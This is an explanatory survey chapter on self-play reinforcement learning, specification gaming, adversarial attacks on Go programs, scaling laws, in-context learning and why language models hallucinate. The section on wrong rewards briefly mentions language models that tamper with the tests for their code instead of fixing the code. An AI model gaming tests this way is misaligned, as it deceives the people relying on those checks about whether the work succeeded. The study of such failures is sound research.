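AlphaGo Zero, from the company DeepMind, showed in 2017 that self-play could work in Go too. Its predecessor AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had started by learning to predict the moves of human experts. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, $p$, and an estimate of who will win, $v$. It starts with random parameters,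 and training repeats these steps:

1. From the current position, the program searches ahead with 1,600 simulations. Each one follows moves that have done well so far, that the network considers likely, or that the search has rarely tried.
2. The program picks a move according to how often the search visited each one, and does the same for the other side.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, $z$, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move.
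4. Gradient descent moves the network's probabilities $p$ towards the search's probabilities $\pi$, and its estimate $v$ towards $z$.
5. The updated network plays the next games, for both sides.

The loss in step 4 is

$$L = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\|\theta\|^2$$

where the last term discourages large parameters. The middle term is the cross-entropy from supervised learning, except that a search supplies the label and not a person.

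*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) includes a chess position that shows how search improves on the network. White can force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen. The network of Leela Chess Zero, an open copy of DeepMind's method, gave this move a probability of 16% and a weaker knight move 61%. The search had found the mate after looking at 15 positions. If the search puts nearly all its visits on the sacrifice, the cross-entropy term pushes that move's score up by about $1 - 0.16 = 0.84$. Search turns good moves into labels, which avoids the weak average push that reward alone gives to a move the network rarely plays.

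How well a program learns also depends on its opponent. A beginner who only plays champions loses every game, so the results don't show which moves were better. A program playing a copy of itself wins about half the time, which gives it both wins and losses to learn from. As the network improves, so do its opponent and the search that produces the next labels.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained the same architecture to predict the moves of human experts. This second network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-play program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Self-play can keep improving a program after it matches human players, when an imitator would already have a perfect score, because the program's training labels improve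 as it does and the rules of the game determine which moves win.

Search remained important during play as well as in training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network alone, always choosing the move with the highest probability, reached 3,055, close to the rating of the 2015 AlphaGo that beat the European champion. A gap of 200 Elo points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games, and by the same formula the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games.

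*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. Almost all the settings stayed the same, though each game again had its own network. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, then a world-champion program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, so it was evidently much better at choosing which to examine.

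This success depended on three conditions. AlphaZero had the exact rules, which its search used to generate future positions and to recognize a finished game. It could start another game with almost no effort, and losing did no harm. The score was also clear, because nobody disputes who won a game of chess. DQN could do without the rules, but it still needed a score and a game that it could restart at will. Driving a car in traffic meets none of these conditions, because other drivers follow no exact rules, crashes do harm, and good driving is hard to score.

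### How much play it takes

A later version of DQN, which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015 as *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained for the equivalent of about 38 days of play on each game. The professional games tester whose scores served as the human standard had practised for about two hours, so the network had roughly 450 times as much play. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would reach about 180,000. (The comparison is a little unfair to the networks, since a person brings a lifetime of experience with moving objects and a network starts with nothing.)

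AlphaZero's 44 million training games of chess took nine hours because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated them in parallel. A robot arm that needs ten seconds per attempt would take about 14 years to make as many attempts, even if it never stopped or broke.

When rewards are very rare, learning can require an impractical amount of play. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb ladders, cross gaps and avoid a skull to reach a key before scoring any points. An Atari joystick and button allow up to 18 actions. If a reward required ten particular actions in a row, random play would find it about once in $18^{10}$, or 3.6 trillion, tries. The odds are better in the real game because many different sequences reach the key, but the 2015 DQN still scored zero. Until the system finds a first reward, the Bellman equation has no reward to pass back to earlier moves.

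One solution is to start closer to the reward. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) began training attempts from points saved during human games, and did substantially better than earlier methods on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) did this without a human player. The program kept a list of the situations it had reached, returned to a promising one and explored from there. Both methods depend even more on easy resets, because the game has to restart from the middle. Other researchers gave the agent an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. By 2020, according to *Learning to Play*, an agent that adapted its way of learning to each game had succeeded on a standard set of 57 Atari games.

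### Wrong rewards and wrong aims

An agent can also score highly in training without learning the intended task. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. People play to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

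This is specification gaming, in which training raises the reward but the system earns it by doing something the designers did not want, because the reward fails to measure what they did want. A recent example is language models that tamper with the tests for their code instead of fixing the code. Mnih and colleagues mention an older case, in which a program evolved strategies that exploited design flaws in several Atari games. They also changed the reward for their own system, DQN. To keep training stable, they counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, so a large bonus was worth no more than a small one, and they acknowledged that this might hurt DQN's play.

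Goal misgeneralization looks similar but has a different cause. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded for getting the coin, which is what the designers wanted. But in training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and when the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still jumped over gaps and avoided monsters, so it had kept its skills but wasn't using them to get the coin.

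As with the shortcuts that image classifiers learn, training did not separate the two aims, because "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in every training level.

The two failures differ in the reward the system earns while it misbehaves. The boat earned a high reward as it circled, whereas the CoinRun agent earned nothing by running past the coin. *CoastRunners* therefore needs a different reward, such as one for finishing the race, because training longer on the old one only makes the circling more efficient. CoinRun needs different training levels, and Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a small share of them made the agent much more likely to go for it. As with the pneumonia networks, somebody must first notice the pattern in the training data, which here is that the coin is always in the same place.

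Sometimes a change to the game also disrupts an agent's skills. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on *Breakout*, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The agent's score collapsed when they moved the paddle slightly higher on the screen, a change a person would hardly notice. A network trained with the paddle always at one height gets no reward for learning that the height doesn't matter.

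### Beating a superhuman Go program

Self-play does not cure this kind of weakness, even though the opponent is always trying to win. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, a strong open-source Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They kept KataGo's network fixed and rewarded the adversary for winning. The adversary won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman, but it played so badly in general that human amateurs could beat it.

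In the most effective attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around some of the adversary's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack is simple enough for people to use. Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

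Self-play doesn't expose the weakness because both sides share it. A copy of KataGo also evaluates the ring as safe, so it rarely attacks one, and training rarely includes a game lost because of that error. This is another case of distribution shift, but here an opponent creates it on purpose.

Once people knew about the attack, the obvious response was to train on it. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences, each time training a new adversary against the defended program:

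| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions with rings that people had constructed | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 81% |
| A different type of network (a vision transformer) | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the old attack, but most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. Such a problem should be easy to fix in Go, since the rules are exact and anyone can generate as many examples of the attack as they like. The result suggests that the programs had learned to recognize particular rings without learning the general rule for when a ring is safe.

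### A rule that self-play did not learn

Zhou and Riis studied Nim, a game for which the general rule for winning is known exactly. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The study first appeared in 2022, and the journal *Machine Learning* later published it. It reached a wider audience in March 2026, when *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games*, an article on the news site Ars Technica, covered it.

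A player can work out the winning move by writing the heaps in binary. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, this gives

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The player to move loses against perfect play if every column contains an even number of 1s. Here the eights and ones columns each contain an odd number. Taking the whole heap of 9 makes the count in every column even, so that move wins. Whether a count is odd or even is called its parity.

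Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on this game. With five heaps, its network correctly identified the winning player about 90% of the time. This fell to a little over 60% with six heaps and near 50% with seven, no better than guessing. With seven heaps, the program's moves were also close to random.

Parity is hard for a network to learn because a single hidden digit leaves the answer equally likely to be odd or even. A network that takes most of the digits into account is therefore no more accurate than one that ignores them all, whereas somebody who sees three quarters of a chess board can usually make a fair guess at who is ahead. This leaves gradient descent with almost no slope to follow. Self-play then stalls as well, because the network gives the search no useful guidance and games between poor players label many positions with the wrong winner.

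More search did not reliably help. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take 7 from the last heap, but the network gave 97.4% of its probability to taking 8. The published percentages imply that the search used only about nine of its roughly 4.2 million simulations on the winning move. Search can correct a network that gives the good move some chance, as it did with the queen sacrifice, but it can overlook a move that the network has practically ruled out.

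To check whether parity was the cause, Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments with five heaps. In one, they changed the rules so that each player owned some of the heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the same program learned it within ten rounds of training. In the other, they kept the normal rules but replaced the network with tables that stored an entry for each position. The tables were about twice as accurate as the network at choosing moves.

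The change of rules is good evidence that the training code worked and that parity was the obstacle. The tables are weaker evidence because they were only about 80% accurate at judging who was winning, no better than the network. Both controls also used the five-heap game, where the network had done best. The program was tiny by DeepMind's standards, with 50 to 100 simulations per move and eight processors, and Zhou and Riis say they have not proved that the method cannot master Nim. The failure may also depend on the network's input. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* page describes a follow-up by Riis in which a network given both the previous and current positions could learn a local rule for restoring the balance, while one given only the current position tended to stay near chance.

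The program's rating against its own earlier versions rose even though it still judged positions poorly. Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it wins from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in any position that can arise. Self-play rewards only the champion's skill. A champion can steer games towards positions it knows, but an opponent such as KataGo's adversary can steer them towards unfamiliar ones.

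### Learning a model of the game

AlphaZero needs exact rules to search, but a program can also learn to predict the effects of its actions and use those predictions to search or practise, which is called model-based RL. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi while searching with a learned model instead of the rules. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye, Liu and colleagues built on MuZero with EfficientZero, which averaged above the human standard across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. So DQN needed a huge amount of play largely because of its method, rather than because it learned from reward.

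By 2025, the approach worked in much richer games. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, which used one set of settings for more than 150 tasks. In the building game *Minecraft*, it learned to find diamonds without any human examples, which requires a long series of steps such as making tools. It improves its policy mostly on imagined sequences that its model generates, so it gets more practice out of each real step. (It did receive a small reward for each new item on the way to a diamond, so the reward was less sparse than in *Montezuma's Revenge*.)

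Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without practicing in the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a model on recordings of people playing *Minecraft*, then used RL inside that model. The resulting agent found diamonds in the real game, but in fewer than 1% of attempts. This method reduces the need for an environment that is easy to reset, which matters most for robots, but it requires human data again. It also adds a new way to fail, because the policy can learn to exploit errors in the model, as the *CoastRunners* boat exploited the score.

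An agent that learns a model of its environment still needs a clear reward. In 2025, Silver and Sutton called for an "era of experience", in which agents learn mostly from their own actions in the world. Their proposal depends on finding clear rewards outside games.

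## Learning to predict text, 2018 to 2022

A network can learn to predict the next token in a text without labels or a score, because the text already contains that token. Around 2018, researchers began training networks on large amounts of ordinary text and then fine-tuning them for particular tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how these language models grew from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 175 billion in GPT-3, the model the paper introduced. Fine-tuning still took thousands of labelled examples for each new task. GPT-3 could do many tasks without fine-tuning, even though it had been trained only to predict the next token.

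### What the next token can teach

A model can lower its loss by learning anything that helps it predict the next token. Grammar helps after "the keys to the cabinet", where "are" is more likely than "is", and geography helps after "the capital of Australia is". On a web page that prints each English sentence followed by its French translation, being able to translate lowers the loss on the French text. Developers don't have to identify these as separate tasks or collect examples for each one.

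Some words require a calculation to predict, such as the last word of "Pens cost three euros each, and Maria paid for four with a twenty-euro note, so her change in euros was eight." The table shows how the loss on that word falls as a predictor uses more of the sentence, if it treats the remaining candidates as equally likely.

| What the predictor uses | Remaining candidates | Loss |
|---|---|---|
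| Nothing | 100,000 tokens | 11.5 |
| A number up to 100 comes next | 1 to 100 | 4.6 |
| Change is less than the note | 1 to 19 | 2.9 |
| Each pen costs three euros | 2, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17 | 1.8 |
| Maria bought four | 8 | 0 |

To reach the last row, a network has to keep track of the price, the number of pens and the value of the note, and combine them correctly. It could memorize this one sentence, but not every variant with other prices and amounts. Each row has a lower loss than the one above, so training can get there gradually. A reward for correct answers would give "seven" and "Tuesday" the same score, and in Nim even knowing most of the digits didn't help.

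The target is whatever people wrote, true or not, which is one reason that language models produce plausible falsehoods (hallucinations).

### The scaling law

Sentences like Maria's are rare, so learning to finish them hardly changes the average loss over a large collection of text. The average itself falls in a very regular way as networks and datasets grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to their final losses:

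$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss per token, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people can continue most sentences in more than one way. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of training. The constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how large these two terms are and how fast they shrink. The fit gave $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. (These values depend on the text and on how it is split into tokens, so Instella-MoE's final loss of about 1.7 does not mean that it predicted text almost perfectly.)

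Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so for a fixed amount of computation, a larger network must train on less text. The formula implied that Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, was too large for the computation used to train it. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller model, Chinchilla. The loss figures below are calculated from the fitted constants. MMLU is a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

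| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Extra loss from limited training | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted total loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

The general rule was to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra computation to add parameters.

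Later checks support this rule better than they support the exact constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the formula and got a set of constants that differs from the original set by more than chance would explain. According to *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), the uncertainty range for one exponent should have been more than forty times as wide, but parameters and data should still grow together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that errors of up to 15.2% in the models' parameter counts did not meaningfully change the 20-to-1 ratio.

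The ratio minimizes the cost of training, but developers often depart from it on purpose because a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds the cost of use to the calculation and concludes that, with enough requests, training a smaller model on more text costs less overall.

A lower loss means that a model gives higher probability, on average across the test text, to what people wrote. This average doesn't show which abilities improved. By the formula, Chinchilla's typical probability for the right token was only about 6% higher than Gopher's, yet its MMLU score was 7.6 points higher. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects, but worse in college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and moral scenarios. The formula has no term for mathematics or any other subject, so it could not have predicted either result.

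### In-context learning

GPT-3's most surprising ability was to pick up a task from its prompt, the text that a user gives it to continue. For example, if a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model continues with its French translation. Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning, and they tested it with no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot) and typically 10 to 100 examples (few-shot).

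On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. With several examples, it matched or beat models fine-tuned for the task that also had to answer from memory. On CoQA, which tests conversation about a passage, it scored 81.5 with no examples and 85.0 with several, while its predecessor, GPT-2, had scored 55. Examples tended to help larger models more than smaller ones. But GPT-3 still did badly on some tests, including one on whether one statement follows from another and two of reading comprehension.

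Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters for every later user, while in-context learning leaves them unchanged. The examples in a prompt affect only the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing that prompt, so a new conversation starts without them. The examples also have to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, which for GPT-3 was 2,048 tokens.

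Prediction can teach this because documents often repeat a task. A vocabulary list contains the same kind of translation fifty times, and a model that works out the pattern after three entries has a lower loss on the remaining 47. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), the model infers a concept $c$ that the examples share and predicts accordingly:

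$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(y \mid c, \text{prompt}) \, p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose a prompt contains "2 → 4" and then "5 →". Doubling gives 10 and squaring gives 25. If both patterns are equally common in the training data, the best prediction splits the probability between the two answers. Adding the example "3 → 9" rules out doubling, so nearly all the probability should move to 25.

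On this account, the parameters already contain both rules, and the examples determine which one the model uses. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns some tasks from scratch in the prompt or only recognizes tasks from training. Xie and colleagues tested their explanation on a small artificial dataset, where in-context learning emerged from next-token prediction. They also found that larger models could be better at in-context learning than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, so here too the loss does not reflect a difference in ability.

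### The dispute over understanding

Whether such a model understands what it writes depends partly on what "understand" means. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between an expression and the speaker's communicative intent, which concerns something outside language. On their definition, understanding an expression means recovering that intent. A text collection contains only the expressions, which they call form. They conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

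In Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that knows no English but is brilliant at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies. Then it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It manages small talk, because almost any coherent reply will do. But when the other islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks to fight off a bear, the octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what sticks or bears are.

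Bender and Koller tried a version of the bear question on GPT-2, which produced the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots usually give sensible advice, so the argument's prediction about behaviour now looks wrong. Their success doesn't cleanly refute the argument, because many of them have also trained on images and human ratings. The octopus also had a harder task, since it could learn only from two people's messages, while the web contains many descriptions of what sticks are like and what bears do.

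A second thought experiment concerns a model trained on all the valid Java programs on GitHub, without any sample inputs or outputs. Bender and Koller take a program's meaning to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. But ordinary training text includes tutorials and forum posts that print programs together with their results. Those results are also text, so form can contain direct evidence of a program's meaning. It is much harder to claim this for words that refer to physical objects, such as "stick".

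The main empirical reply is that a network trained on form can build an internal model of whatever produced that form. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested this with Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8 by 8 board and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. The paper trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played in each game, without the rules or any depiction of the board.

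The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization does not explain this, because the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

The researchers then tested whether the network represented the board internally. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a feature from a network's internal numbers. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. The best probe had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

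A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also changed the internal numbers until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, averaging 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions judged against the same board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

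Later studies strengthened the result. Li and colleagues had needed a fairly complex probe, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a simple linear probe can work on the same model if each disc is labeled as belonging to the current player or the opponent, not as black or white. Yuan and Søgaard repeated the test on seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

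So prediction can produce more than a list of word patterns. How much more is another matter. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, in which the planets moved according to Newton's laws. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, from the geometry of ellipses. Newton explained them with a law of gravity that applies to other problems as well:

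$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. If the network had learned something like this law, a little fine-tuning should have been enough for it to predict forces, but its predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues then searched for the formula that best described these predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all wrong, and three did not include distance. When the predictions came from a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the correct law every time.

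The test is somewhat unfair to the network. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so the positions reveal very little about that mass, while the comparison model received both masses, $m_1$ and $m_2$. But the positions do show the planet's distance from the sun, and the network did not learn how force depends on distance either. The cause of the failure is still under study and is the central question of *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). Vafa and colleagues note that a different kind of network, with Newton's laws of motion built into its design, had recovered the law of gravity from orbital data.

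They also returned to Othello, taking networks that already predicted moves well and fine-tuning them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board often contained errors, but its legal moves frequently matched those on the true board. On other new tasks that depended on the board, the networks tended to give similar outputs for different boards with the same legal moves.

This is consistent with the training objective. Next-token loss trains a network to distinguish two situations only if the difference between them changes the probability of some later token. A network that predicts Othello moves needs to represent the parts of the board that determine which moves are legal, but a network can predict orbits without representing forces. Othello-GPT therefore counters the claim that prediction teaches only surface patterns, but it does not show that predicting text produces a complete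 model of the world. It also does not settle Bender and Koller's claim about intent, because the moves in a random game do not express anyone's intent. The dispute is still open, and a 2026 textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues), covers the sceptical case and the replies to it separately.

### Coverage

Later training depends more on whether a base model ever produces a good answer than on whether it understands the question, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that appear among the model's attempts. The probability that a base model gives to good answers is called its coverage, and average loss does not reliably predict it.

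The table compares two invented models. The loss is the average cross-entropy on the correct answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 50% on nine questions in ten, one in a billion on the rest | 5% on every question |
| Average loss | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Questions solved with one attempt | 45% | 5% |
| Questions solved with 100 attempts | 90% | 99.4% |

The last two rows show pass@1 and pass@100, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Model A has the lower loss and a much higher pass@1, but on a tenth of the questions it has almost no chance of answering correctly, even with reinforcement learning. On every question, Model B gets at least one correct answer in more than half of all groups of 16 attempts.

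Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make the idea exact. Let $\pi$ be the distribution of answers $y$ to a prompt $x$ in the data, and $\hat\pi$ the model's distribution. Then

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of answers in the data that are at least $N$ times less likely under the model than in the data, so a lower value is better, although the name suggests the opposite. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling to work, where the model makes $N$ attempts and a checker keeps the best.

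In experiments on a graph reasoning task, the gap between the model's probabilities and the data's kept shrinking during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage also predicted success better than the gap did. A developer who chooses the model version with the lowest loss may therefore get a worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

In the experiments, coverage after training didn't depend on the length of the answer. The total gap does grow with length, because small errors in the probability of each token add up, and a bound based on that gap would suggest that the number of attempts must rise exponentially with length. But Chen and colleagues prove that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage well before the total gap is small.

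All of this assumes that the data contain good answers in the first place. If only a tenth of the answers in the data are correct, the guarantee for the task becomes ten times weaker, and if none are, there is no guarantee. (Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can go beyond what the base model already covers.)

### Pretraining in 2025 and 2026

Following the scaling law takes more text than developers can easily find. Parameters and tokens grow in proportion, so a developer who uses ten times the computation needs about 3.2 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, about six and a half times the 33 trillion used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. People do not write fast enough to keep up with many such increases. Hoffmann and colleagues also expected larger datasets to help only if the text was good.

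DeepSeek-V4-Pro had about 21 training tokens for each of its 1.6 trillion parameters, which is close to Chinchilla's ratio. It uses only 49 billion of those parameters for any one token, and it had over 670 training tokens for each parameter in that smaller count. Chinchilla's ratio came from networks that use all their parameters for every token, so neither figure shows directly whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro had too much text or too little.

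When text is scarce, developers can repeat it. Chinchilla saw most of its training data about once, but it went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. The scaling law counts every token as new, but repeated tokens should eventually be worth less, because a network can lower its loss on them by memorizing. Repetition can still be useful in moderation, as in the mid-training mixture from Singhal and colleagues.

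Another response is synthetic data, text that other models generate. One risk that Van Duijn and colleagues list is model collapse, in which models trained on model output gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. Chen and colleagues give a simple example of how this can start. If an event has a small probability $p$, a sample of $1/p$ cases has about a 37% chance of not containing it. A model fitted to a sample without the event gives it a probability of zero, and each later generation of models can lose other events.

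But if developers keep only the programs that pass their tests, the synthetic data can contain a higher share of correct answers than the model's usual output. The model still has to produce a rare solution at least once before a filter can keep it. Distillation also helps, by getting more information out of each token.

Mid-training addresses a different shortage, the lack of agent sessions in ordinary text. A base model may assign almost no probability to the steps that find and fix a bug, and continued training on agent sessions presumably raises that probability. This would help explain the gains Singhal and colleagues measured.

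Increasing model size and training data still improves prediction, but with diminishing returns. Using Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, halving the extra loss from limited size takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the extra loss from limited training takes about 12 times as many tokens. Doing both takes roughly 90 times the computation. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12 times as many tokens would be about 400 trillion tokens. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a growing role for learning at the time of use, when a model reads examples, instructions and the results of its own actions. This requires no further pretraining, but how well the model can use what it reads depends on its earlier training.

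## Errors that come from predicting text, 2020 to 2026

A language model's most familiar error is hallucination, a false statement that sounds plausible. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

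Larger networks and more training text make such errors rarer, but some result from the prediction task itself and would occur even if the text contained no false statements. Next-token prediction also helps explain some stranger failures, such as when a model can name Tom Cruise's mother but can't identify him as her son when given only her name.

### Why fitting text well produces false statements

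Kalai and colleagues start from an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. Half the statements in their imagined test come from the training text, which they assume is all true. The other half are random picks from the plausible errors. A language model can do this sorting without further training, because it already gives every statement a probability. It calls a statement valid if that probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. They prove that

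$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the chance that a statement the model writes is false, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the test the model sorts wrongly, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often statements above the threshold appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text.

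The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. The first is a false statement above the threshold. It has a weight of $1/(2|E|)$ in the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, which is more than twice that weight. The second is a true statement below the threshold. If such statements make up 30% of the training text, a calibrated model also puts about 30% of its probability below the threshold. There are only a few true statements there, and each gets at most $1/|E|$, so most of the 30% must go to false ones.

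A birthday that never appears in the training text, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as invalid and is wrong on half the test. With $\delta = 0$, the bound is $2 \times 0.5 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, which matches how often a random date is wrong.

A model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know". But people seldom write that where a birthday belongs, so $\delta$ would be large, and training on cross-entropy pushes $\delta$ towards zero. If $\delta$ isn't zero, scaling the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold up or down would lower the loss. The errors therefore result from matching the text well. Later training, including training on human ratings, can move a model away from this kind of calibration, so the errors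 are not inevitable in a finished system.

The bound also suggests which errors to expect. Spelling follows patterns, so a network can tell good spelling from bad and rarely misspells. Networks also make errors when they represent a problem badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3". It reads the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word first and correctly counted one.

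### Birthdays that appear once

For facts without a pattern, the number of errors depends on how many facts the training text misses, which we can estimate from the facts that appear only once. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the text concern somebody whose birthday appears only once. If you removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer covered that person. So the next statement from the same source also has about a 20% chance of concerning somebody new. A calibrated model can only guess in those cases, so we should expect it to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The model may still answer correctly about the birthdays that appear once, but their share lets us estimate how many others it has never seen.

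The full theorem is less tidy. With a singleton rate $s$ (the 20%) and $N$ training examples, it gives, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

For a calibrated model and 100 million birthday statements, this bound gives an error rate of at least 18%. For a million statements, the minimum is only about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible for large collections.

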